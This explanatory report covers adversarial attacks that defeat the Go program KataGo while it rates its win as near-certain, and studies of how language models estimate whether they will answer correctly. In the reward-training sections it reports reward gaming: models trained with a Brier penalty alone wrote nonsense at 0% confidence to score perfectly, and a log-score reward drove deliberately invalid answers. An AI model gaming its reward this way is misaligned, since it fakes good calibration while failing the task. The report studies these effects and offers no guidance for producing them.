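| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits. Ten million visits would take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. With only 50 games played at ten million visits, the adversary's true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but even the low end is remarkable for an adversary that loses to amateurs. More search helps KataGo against the attack, but far too slowly to be a practical defence.

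People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning gave almost no warning of defeat. It typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring. In some games it swung wildly before settling on a loss. AlphaGo's estimate of about 70% in game four implied a 30% chance of losing, while KataGo's remained close to 100% for many moves after the position was beyond saving.

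The adversary's own network evaluated the same games, but its estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident. This network was a far worse Go player, but it had learned from thousands of games in which rings were captured. A network with the right training examples could therefore detect the danger from the board.

Wang and colleagues also compared the activity inside KataGo's network on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, then diverged strongly in a few channels of the 26th. Training on cyclic positions changed the same channels. A detector trained on marked examples, like the scorers Kale fitted to language models, might be able to use this difference to flag a ring.

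### Defences and the gift attack

Since December 2022, Wu has started a small share of KataGo's training games from positions in which a cyclic attack is already under way. The share was 0.08% at first and later grew to a few tenths of a percent. This worked well against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new network, it won 47% of 400 games against that network at 4,096 visits per move, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

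Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks with this defence and tried two others. In one, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, with 18% of KataGo's training games played against the latest adversary. In the other, they built a new Go program using a vision transformer instead of KataGo's usual convolutional network. A convolutional network processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, so it might have trouble recognising a large ring, whereas a transformer can relate distant points directly.

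| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
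| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, by the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder and more computationally demanding but did not stop them. After nine rounds of training, KataGo beat the adversaries it had already faced, usually in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It then lost to new variants that human players found similar and no harder to defend against. The separate adversary, which won 81% of its games at 512 visits, needed less than 5% of the computation spent on the defended network. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so extra search did protect the network in this case.

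The vision transformer reached roughly the level of top human professionals with 32,768 visits. It still lost to a cyclic adversary trained against it, and at 512 visits it also lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never played it. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks do not cause this weakness and that self-play is the most likely remaining cause.

The type of network may still matter. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues mixed convolutional and transformer layers and trained the resulting network on human games. On 24 games from the cyclic adversary, it had what they call an attack probability of 24%, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network trained in the same way. But they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo's history suggests that a defence can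 seem to work until someone does. KataGo's release of May 2026 added experimental support for training transformers, and a later version can play with them. It is not yet known whether these networks are any harder to attack.

The gift attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones in a position where KataGo would normally capture one back, but the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, makes the recapture illegal. The adversary uses this to revive a group of stones that had seemed dead.

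KataGo's developer, in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research by the non-profit FAR.AI, explained that both the policy and the value outputs miss a problem only two or three moves away. The network's estimates for these positions did not change when the developer switched between versions of the superko rule, although the rule decides the result. The same shape is common in ordinary games, where it is nearly always harmless. Because the problem is so close, search corrects it much more easily than it corrects a cyclic error, and the attack works less well when KataGo has many visits.

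### Why the error forecast may miss these attacks

KataGo's error output was designed to detect positions where the network's estimate is unreliable, and a ring about to be captured is an extreme example. KataGo reports the predicted error for any position, so it would be easy to check whether it rises in such positions, but no one appears to have published this measurement. The way the output is trained suggests that the predicted error would often stay low, but this is an inference.

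The main reason is that the training compares the network with KataGo's own searches. Suppose the network gives a 99% chance of winning when the ring is already lost. The searches give the same estimate for 20 turns, then fall to 1%. By the formula above, the searches after that carry only 2.6% of the weight, so the reference value is about 96% and the recorded error is under 3 points, while the real error is 98 points. When the network and the search make the same mistake for long enough, the training data labels the position as one where the network was right.

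Cyclic positions were also rare in the training games. According to KataGo's developer, self-play explores ordinary fights between groups reasonably well, but rings come up too rarely for the network to learn them properly. Rings come in very many kinds, depending on their size, what is inside them and how many empty points each group has left, and learning about one kind does not seem to help enough with the others. The error output learns from the same games, so it has too few examples of rings as well.

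A smaller experiment shows how this can happen. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) trained AlphaZero, the program on which KataGo's design is based, on a game small enough to check every position. AlphaZero played optimally, yet its value network was wrong about many positions and sometimes very confidently predicted a loss in a winning position. The errors were concentrated in positions that AlphaZero had rarely or never visited in training. Optimal play did not lead to those positions, so training did not correct the errors.

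*Approximate exploitability* (2020) describes how an adversary got another version of AlphaZero to pass when it should have played on. The program predicted a win until the end. Its policy network gave passing such a low probability that the search hardly examined the move until late in the game. Its value network then gave the resulting position the highest possible score, and the search had too few visits left to overcome the mistake. Search in this type of program relies on both networks, and they had failed together.

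We should also expect a low predicted error when the estimate is 99%, because the network has learned in training that such estimates are usually accurate. If they are right on average over the training games, their mean squared error is at most $0.99\times0.01=0.0099$, which is a root-mean-square error of about 10 percentage points. To predict a large error for a ring, the network would have to recognise a feature that marks the position as an exception.

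The forecast might still do better than argued above. It rises during fights, and a cyclic attack involves a fight between very large groups. Even a small rise could be informative if it were larger than in other positions with a 99% estimate. The training data for networks since December 2022 also includes some rings, so their error outputs have had relevant examples to learn from. However, because the forecast covers only about six turns, those examples would mainly train it to predict an imminent collapse, when the ring may already be impossible to save.

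A researcher could settle much of this by taking positions from the published attack games, matching them with ordinary positions that have the same estimated chance of winning, and calculating an AUROC for the predicted error. For now, the evidence shows only that KataGo's error forecast improves its play in general, and that networks with this forecast still lose to attacks while rating a win as nearly certain. Language models pose a similar problem when they repeat the same wrong answer, because checking their answers for disagreement doesn't reveal the error.

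### Tests against a perfect player

These attacks all involve an opponent trying to produce unusual positions. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, looked for errors without such an opponent. They used endgame puzzles in which most of the board is settled and a few small areas remain. A separate program can solve these exactly by working out the value of each area and combining the results, which shows for certain whether a move wins or loses.

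They started with 22 published problems in which White, to move, wins by half a point with perfect play. They then made easier positions by having the solver play out some of the problems and by removing parts of another. The table shows the share of positions in which KataGo's strong network chose a winning move.

| Set | Positions | Without search | With 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
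| Problems redrawn with clear boundaries | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Even a program that rarely errs can lose a game, since one mistake is enough to lose a half-point lead. Playing against the solver from the perfect-game positions, with 500 visits per move, KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of games.

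Longer searches did not reliably fix the errors. Husna and Müller doubled the number of visits ten times, from 100 to 102,400. On the harder sets, the weak network's performance rose steadily, while the strong network's improved at first and then got worse.

In one of the original problems, the only winning move is at K1. KataGo never settled on it, even with more than 200,000 visits. Its estimate of White's chance of winning stayed below 40% for every move, although White had a certain win. After about 25,600 visits, almost all further visits went to F11, a losing move that the policy network had initially rated as unlikely.

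In another problem, a short search found a winning move, but with a longer search the estimate for that move fell and KataGo switched to a losing one. Its estimates were high for winning and losing moves alike, whereas an ideal program would give every winning move close to 100% and every losing move close to 0%. KataGo also computes a lower confidence bound for each move, a more pessimistic figure that allows for uncertainty in the search, but this too remained high for the losing moves. A user could not have told from either figure that the chosen move lost the game.

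These puzzles are harder than typical endgames. Many contain long corridors of nearly equal value, where the right order of moves decides half a point, and the network often chooses a simple capture that is worth slightly less. Husna and Müller did not examine the error output, so it may have been high in the positions KataGo got wrong. Their results do show a limit of checking a short search against a long one. In the second problem, the short search found the winning move, and a program that relied on the longer search would have switched to a losing move.

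## Language models trained to predict whether they will answer correctly

KataGo learned to predict its own error by comparing its first estimate of a position with the results of its later searches. The comparison is simpler for a question-answering model because an answer key supplies the outcome. Researchers can have a model answer thousands of questions, mark its answers against the key, and train the model to predict the marks.

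### Two forecasts from 2022

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict whether they would answer correctly. They studied two probabilities, P(True) and P(IK), where IK stands for "I know".

P(True) measures a model's confidence in an answer it has already given. The researchers show the model the question and its answer, then ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A). This took no training, only up to 20 worked examples in the prompt. Without these examples, P(True) mostly stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. With them, it was reasonably calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. For short answers, showing the model five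 of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped. If its attempts at naming the third US president include Jefferson twice and three other names once each, the model has some evidence that it is unsure.

The model estimates P(IK) before answering, so it sees only the question. Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each question 30 times, with some randomness. If 20 answers were right and 10 wrong, they put 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" into the training set. They gave the network an extra output and trained the whole model to predict the labels. The best prediction for that question is its success rate, 67%.

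"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" compares two versions of a model trained to predict whether it will answer correctly. One was trained on trivia questions alone, and the other on trivia, arithmetic, short Python programs and LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. Neither was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To calculate AUROC, a measure of how well the predictions separate known from unknown questions, the paper counts a question as known if more than half of the model's 30 answers to it were right.

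| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The version trained on trivia had a high AUROC on arithmetic because it ranked the questions very well, but its Brier score was mediocre because its confidence did not match its accuracy. On LAMBADA it gave low confidence to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 it would have received by always giving 50%. Its confidence on new tasks was mostly too low, so a system that relied on it would have declined many questions it could answer.

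P(IK) responded to information that had not appeared in training. For a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. They found only slight evidence that P(IK) was specific to the model making the prediction.

### Accuracy and output consistency

A good AUROC does not show what a forecast depends on. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated this with ten open-weight models, each small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The models answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, with four or ten options, without first writing out any reasoning.

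Every set was split by topic into training and test questions. In medicine, for example, the training questions covered 18 subjects, including surgery and pharmacology, and the test questions covered ophthalmology, physiology and skin. The arithmetic test consisted of multiplications by a one-digit number, and the training set contained harder multiplications as well as additions and subtractions of every size. The arithmetic test questions were therefore much closer to their training questions than the medical test questions were to theirs.

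Multiple choice allowed them to calculate two quantities exactly. Let $x$ be the question with its $M$ options, and $p(\cdot\mid x)$ the probabilities that the model gives to the options. The model's accuracy on that question is the probability it gives to the right option $a^*$:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(x)=p(a^*\mid x).$$

Its output consistency is

$$\mathrm{Con}(x)=1-\frac{H\bigl(p(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)}{\log M},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_{j=1}^{M}p_j\log p_j.$$

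$H$ is the entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread. Output consistency is 0 when the model gives every option the same probability and 1 when it puts all the probability on one option. The formula does not use the answer key, so output consistency is the same whether the favoured option is right or wrong.

Yax and colleagues copied each model, added a small set of adjustable weights to the copy, and attached a linear probe, a scorer of the same form as Kale's, to its final layer. They trained the copy and the probe to minimise the squared difference between the probe's output and the original model's accuracy. The trained copy could no longer answer questions, so in effect it became a separate predictor of the original model's accuracy.

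Before training, the models were asked to state their chance of being right as a percentage. These percentages had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on the held-out topics, and it did better than the stated percentages for every model and dataset.

The jump from 0.04 to 0.73 overstates what the models learned from training, because the researchers also changed how they elicited confidence, from a percentage stated in words to a probe on the network's internal representations. An untrained probe gives arbitrary numbers, so they could not directly compare its results before and after training. Kale's scorers had already shown that hidden representations can contain information missing from the stated percentage. Fitting a probe to the unchanged models would have shown how much of the 0.73 came from information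 they already contained.

### A question reliably answered wrongly

Yax and colleagues then plotted confidence against accuracy for the individual questions. For Qwen3.5-9B on the medical test, the points formed a U. Confidence was high on questions the model nearly always answered correctly and lower on those with middling accuracy. It was higher again on many questions with accuracy close to zero, because the model kept choosing the same wrong option.

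Plotting the same confidence against output consistency turned the U-shaped curve into something close to a straight line. Confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, although the model had been trained to predict accuracy.

Take a hypothetical question about an eye disease with four options. The model puts 95% on a wrong option and divides the other 5% equally, so the right option gets about 1.7%. The entropy is

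$$H=-\bigl(0.95\ln 0.95+3\times0.0167\ln 0.0167\bigr)\approx0.253,$$

and the output consistency is $1-0.253/\ln 4\approx0.82$. If the model had put the 95% on the right option instead, its consistency would also have been 0.82.

| | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 95% on the right option | 95% | 0.82 |
| 95% on a wrong option | 1.7% | 0.82 |
| 25% on each option | 25% | 0 |

A forecaster that can detect only how consistent the model's answers are has to give the first two questions the same confidence. Suppose that when its answers are this consistent, the model's most common answer is right four times out of five. The forecast that minimises squared error is then $0.8\times95+0.2\times1.7\approx76\%$ for both questions. This is correct on average, but 19 percentage points too low for the question the model gets right and about 75 too high for the one it gets wrong.

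The same arithmetic explains why confidence in the medical plot never fell below 25%, the level of chance. If the favourite were right only one time in four, the calculation would give $0.25\times95+0.75\times1.7\approx25\%$, and a model that does better than chance will get a higher figure. To forecast 2%, the model would need a sign that this particular favourite is wrong.

On arithmetic, Qwen3.5-9B apparently had such signs. Its confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency, and was low on problems where the model reliably picked a wrong option. On average, the other models' confidence also tracked accuracy more closely than consistency in arithmetic, and the reverse in medicine and the academic subjects.

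### Why arithmetic was different

One possible explanation is that arithmetic errors are easier for a network to detect. Another is that the arithmetic test questions were closer to the training questions, which Yax and colleagues checked by testing every trained model on all the datasets. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on medical and academic ones. The predictions of models trained on medical or academic questions tracked consistency on every dataset, including arithmetic. Therefore, only models trained on similar problems could predict arithmetic errors.

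The pattern also held for individual questions. The researchers used a program that places texts with similar meanings close together to measure how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the nearest training questions. The further a question was from the training data, the closer the model's confidence was to its consistency and the further it was from its accuracy. The correlation with distance was 0.49, so distance explains only part of the pattern.

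The models' confidence began to follow consistency early in training. After further training on medical and academic questions, it followed accuracy almost perfectly on those questions, but on the held-out topics it still followed consistency. The models had learned which individual training questions they got wrong, and this did not help with new topics.

Yax and colleagues retrained all the models with the probe halfway through the network to check whether it had picked up consistency only from the final layer, where the network is about to turn its numbers into probabilities for the options. On the medical test, confidence still followed consistency more closely than accuracy, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.76, but most of the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic disappeared. Information about consistency is therefore present well before the network produces an answer.

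Yax and colleagues compare consistency with first-person knowledge, because the model detects a property of its own state. They compare accuracy on familiar topics with third-person knowledge, because an outside observer could learn it from the model's results. Watson's forecasts for Daily Doubles used third-person knowledge, since they depended on its record in a category. The comparison is useful if not taken too literally, because the experiments measure correlations in small models that answer without reasoning and do not show how a network combines the two signals.

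### Rewards for honest confidence

Yax and colleagues trained a probe to output a number. Other researchers use reinforcement learning to train the model itself to write its confidence next to its answer. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward does not penalise guessing, and a wrong answer earns 0 whether the model states 100% confidence or 10%.

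Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty from this reward. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the confidence that the model writes, the reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2.$$

Suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The expected penalty is the expected Brier score, $(p-q)^2+p(1-p)$, so the expected reward is

$$E[R]=p-(p-q)^2-p(1-p)=p^2-(p-q)^2.$$

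The model's average score is highest when the confidence it writes, $q$, equals its chance of being right, $p$. If that chance is 60%, it scores 0.36 on average by writing 60%, 0.27 by writing 30% and 0.20 by writing 100%. Writing $q=p$ gives an average score of $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The first term of the reward is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model can earn the maximum reward of 0 by writing nonsense with 0% confidence. A model that honestly reports its chance $p$ of being correct earns $-p(1-p)$ on average, which is $-0.24$ for an answer with a 60% chance. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only the Brier penalty, it learned to write nonsense with 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero while its Brier score became perfect. Something similar seems to have happened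 in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). A small Qwen 3 model trained with a Brier score reward solved only 0.13% of the problems on a mathematics test, but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.006 and an AUROC of 0.98, since a model can do very well on both measures if it fails at nearly everything and predicts that it will.

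The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, can penalise an uncertain answer so heavily that a model scores higher by deliberately answering wrongly, even though correct answers earn a reward. Damani and colleagues built a guessing task in which a model trained this way gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time. The same reward did not cause this behaviour on ordinary questions.

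Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, train only the confidence figure and do not use reinforcement learning. After the model has answered, they read the probability $q_i$ that it would write each whole number $i$ from 0 to 100 as its percentage. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

$$\ell=\sum_{i=0}^{100}q_i\left(c-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2.$$

This loss is the Brier score the model would get on average if it drew its percentage from those probabilities. Putting probability on numbers far from the true chance raises the expected loss, so the loss is lowest when all the probability is on the nearest whole number, such as 67 for a true chance of two thirds. The method needs only one marked answer per question, and 2,000 training questions were enough.

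### Results on new kinds of question

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs for two thirds of the training questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Qwen2.5-7B | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, six other sets | AUROC, six other sets |
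|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With Brier penalty | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The penalty barely reduced accuracy, which was 62.1% on HotpotQA compared with 63.0% for the usual reward. Discrimination was nearly as good on the new datasets, but calibration was worse. The average ECE of 0.21 combines errors in opposite directions. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the model got 12% right and was far too confident, with an ECE of 0.34. On common-sense questions it got 91% right and had an ECE of 0.30, which at that accuracy must come mostly from underconfidence. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.52, hardly better than chance.

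The written explanations show that a model can report lower confidence without having found its mistake. One puzzle asked how many different films five friends had watched, given how many each saw and which ones they saw together. The model trained with the penalty answered 71, with 60% confidence, and attributed its uncertainty to an ambiguous phrase in the puzzle. The correct answer was 63, and the model's error was that it didn't subtract the films that smaller groups had watched together.

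ConfTuner's results varied more between models. After training on HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B's ECE on that set fell from 0.48 to 0.04, while a Qwen model's fell only from 0.63 to 0.42. The average AUROC on four new sets rose for all three models that Li and colleagues tested. One of those sets, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that commonly mislead people, so models probably make many consistent errors on it. Llama's AUROC there rose from 0.54 to 0.57 after training, while the other two models reached 0.69.

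*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares a Brier reward with one whose target comes from the entropy of the model's answers, a measure closely related to output consistency. After training on factual questions, both versions were tested on GSM8K. The Brier version had an ECE of 33%, about the same as the untrained model, while the entropy version had an ECE of 3%. Both AUROCs were about 0.67. These results fit Yax and colleagues' finding that consistency is the signal that carries over to new subjects. They also suggest that the choice of reward mainly affects how confident the model is on new questions, and has little effect on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

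*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases the reward on which answers the model would keep and which it would withhold across a set of questions, so each confidence figure matters relative to the others. The method reduced the error rate among the answers the model kept, averaged over different levels of caution. This objective is better for anticipating errors, but the model still needs some evidence to rank a wrong answer it gives consistently below a correct answer it gives consistently.

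### Errors the training can and cannot catch

This difficulty remains even when honesty provably maximises the reward, because the $p$ in the formula is the success rate over all the cases that the model cannot tell apart. If a reliable error and a reliable success look alike inside the network, the model earns the highest average reward by giving them the same confidence. Damani and colleagues note in a related footnote that an answer, once given, is either right or wrong, and that a probability in between describes the limited information of whoever is judging it.

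Training should therefore work best on errors where the model's answers vary, like DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Kalai. Low output consistency signals these errors in any subject, and a model quickly learns to use it. Training can also catch consistent errors if similar ones appeared among the marked examples, as the arithmetic results show. A mistake that the model makes consistently in an unfamiliar subject will usually get high confidence. Yax and colleagues demonstrated this with multiple-choice questions and a probe, but it is only an inference that the same holds for models that reason and write down their confidence.

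Language models repeat the same error often enough to matter. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) gave 100 trivia questions to two models from different families and generated three extra answers to each question. All three extra answers supported the mistake in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

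The same study also offers some evidence against a strict limit. The confidence that the models stated with their answers, without special training, had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement among the extra answers. Stated confidence must have reflected something that agreement missed. It may have been a finer measure of the same thing, since three extra answers give only a rough idea of how concentrated a model's probabilities are. 17 errors are too few to settle this.

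The most dependable remedy is to add marked questions from the new subject, which Watson's developers also needed when they moved it to a different competition. In Kadavath and colleagues' experiment, this raised AUROC on LAMBADA from 0.61 to 0.85. Training on four tasks instead of one helped less, raising AUROC on GSM8K from 0.62 to 0.75, although neither version had trained on problems of that kind. It also left the model overconfident on GSM8K, where the version trained only on trivia had mostly been underconfident.

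## Whether a model's confidence reflects its own ability

A language model's confidence may reflect how hard a question is for most models rather than its own ability to answer it. Similarly, a teacher can often tell which exam questions most of the class will get wrong without knowing anything about a particular student. If a model's confidence tracks only this general difficulty, it will still separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, giving a good AUROC. But it will not reveal weaknesses specific to that model, such as a gap in its training text that other models don't share.

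Tests of self-knowledge can easily fail to separate a model's knowledge of its own ability from its knowledge of which questions are hard in general. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a model answer a question and then say yes or no to whether it knows how to solve it. It counts how often a yes goes with a right answer or a no with a wrong one. A model that knows only which questions are generally hard would do well on this measure. To find out whether a model knows anything about itself in particular, researchers have to compare it with other models.

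### A shared scale of difficulty

Moran and Whiting made this comparison with 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used six benchmarks covering general knowledge, academic subjects, law, two levels of mathematics and scientific programming. The general-knowledge questions came from a reading test, with the Wikipedia passages removed. Each model answered yes or no when asked whether it could answer a question, and separately attempted the question.

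Suppose that all models rank 100 questions in the same order from easy to hard, and that each model has its own cut-off. Model A says yes to the easiest 80 and model B to the easiest 50. They disagree about 30 questions, and A says yes to all of them. If the models were instead drawing on knowledge of their own strengths, B would sometimes say yes where A said no.

A and B rank the questions identically, but the ordinary correlation between their judgements is only 0.5 because their cut-offs differ. Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how closely the underlying scales agree after allowing for the different cut-offs. They then used factor analysis to find how much of the variation in all the models' judgements a single scale can account for.

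On general knowledge, one scale accounted for about 55% of the variation, and the next most important accounted for far less. The pattern was similar but weaker for academic subjects and law. In mathematics and programming, no single scale dominated, and the data violated an assumption of the method, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

A shared scale might be enough to predict a model's results, since these were also largely shared. One scale accounted for about 68% of the variation in which general-knowledge questions the models got right. The two scales had a correlation of 0.59, so questions that the models predicted would be hard tended to be hard. But when Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which nearly all models agreed, the correlation fell to 0.23. On the harder mathematics problems it fell from 0.43 to 0.08. The models' shared scale of predicted difficulty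 mostly identifies the very easy and very hard questions, and is a poor guide to those in between.

### When two models disagree

Factor analysis leaves some variation unexplained, which could be either noise or self-knowledge. To find out which, Moran and Whiting compared pairs of models, A and B. If the models' confidence reflects their own abilities, A should do better than B on questions that A says it can answer and B says it can't. In a hypothetical example, two models judge whether they can answer each of eight questions and then attempt them all.

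| Questions | A's confidence | B's confidence | A's answer | B's answer | Did the more confident model do better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Yes | Yes | Right | Right | Equally confident |
| 4–6 | No | No | Wrong | Wrong | Equally confident |
| 7 | Yes | No | Right | Wrong | Yes |
| 8 | Yes | No | Wrong | Right | No |

A's judgements of which questions it can answer predict its own results well, but they predict B's equally well. Each model is right on four of the five questions A judged it could answer and on none of the three A judged it could not. On the two questions where the models' confidence differs, the more confident model does better once and worse once. The pairwise measure, Kendall's tau (a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1), is therefore zero.

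The real figures were close to this. The average tau was 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on the harder mathematics problems, both small but higher than chance would produce. To see what would happen if each model's self-assessment were private, Moran and Whiting also kept each model's judgement with its result but shuffled the questions separately for each model, so that the models could not share a sense of difficulty. Tau was then much higher than in the real data on every benchmark except the easier mathematics set.

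Even the small remaining effect may not reflect knowledge about particular questions. If model A is stronger than model B and answers yes more often, A will usually do better on the questions where only A answers yes, even if its confidence reflects only a general estimate of its own ability. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the effect disappeared on every benchmark except the easier mathematics set.

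They also tested whether a model's judgement predicts its own results better than the other models' judgements do. They asked selected models the confidence question 20 times each and used the share of yeses as a finer measure. They compared this share with the average yes-or-no judgement of all the models, and with a simple classifier that used surface features of the question and of the model's reasoning about its confidence, such as length and words like "maybe", "wait" and "stuck". The table gives the AUROC of each.

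| Questions | Model | Model's own judgement | Average of all models | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Harder mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
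| Programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The average of all the models was at least as good in every row. Averaging also cancels out the models' individual errors, so this result doesn't prove that a model's own judgement contains no private information. The classifier's results suggest that some models' written text contained signs of doubt that their final yes or no didn't reflect. The pairwise test could have missed a weak signal because it used only one yes or no per question, which treats 60% confidence the same as 95% confidence.

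### Solving the problem to judge it

The easier mathematics set was an apparent exception. Tau averaged 0.072 and did not shrink when the two models were equally accurate. The effect came almost entirely from pairs in which only one model had training in step-by-step reasoning, where the median tau was 0.129. It was not significant between two reasoning models or between two models without such training. As described earlier, the reasoning models often solved the problem when asked only whether they could.

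Moran and Whiting define metacognition as judging one's abilities without exercising them, so they exclude confidence that a model bases on an attempt at the problem. Such confidence could reasonably be counted as another kind of self-assessment, because an attempt uses the model's own abilities and its outcome is therefore information about that model. People also start on a problem to see whether they can do it.

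Attempting a problem reveals only some kinds of failure, though. A model that gets stuck can report it, but one that reaches a wrong answer through plausible reasoning will report that it can solve the problem. The effect may have disappeared between two reasoning models for this reason, or because they differed on too few problems to detect it.

To measure a model's confidence before it attempts a task, researchers have to stop it from working on the task first. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) turned off reasoning in the models that had it, then asked each model how likely it was to solve each of 1,140 Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most gave higher estimates for the tasks they could solve. The experiment did not show whether these models were judging their own ability or recognising tasks that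 are hard for models in general.

### Delegating instead of reporting

A model may have information about itself that it doesn't put into words. It can also produce a plausible "yes, I can" solely because it has learned from human writing how people talk about their abilities. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids this problem by examining models' behaviour instead of relying on their self-reports.

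In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model first takes a test that shows which questions it can answer. It is then given the same questions again and either answers each one or passes it to a teammate, aiming to get as many correct answers for the team as possible. The prompt includes an invented earlier round that shows how good the teammate is. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it got wrong in the test.

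The questions were 447 difficult science problems and 500 obscure factual ones, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. Because a model might delegate questions that look hard, Ackerman controlled for the question's topic, its length, its share of non-alphabetic characters and, for the science problems, people's ratings of its difficulty. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

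Many of the 17 models still tended to answer questions they had got right before and delegate those they had got wrong, and newer models did so more. The effect was weak, with a highest correlation of 0.3 on any set of questions after the controls. If a model knows the answers to half the questions and delegates half of the questions, a correlation of 0.3 means it answers 65% of the questions it knows and 35% of those it doesn't.

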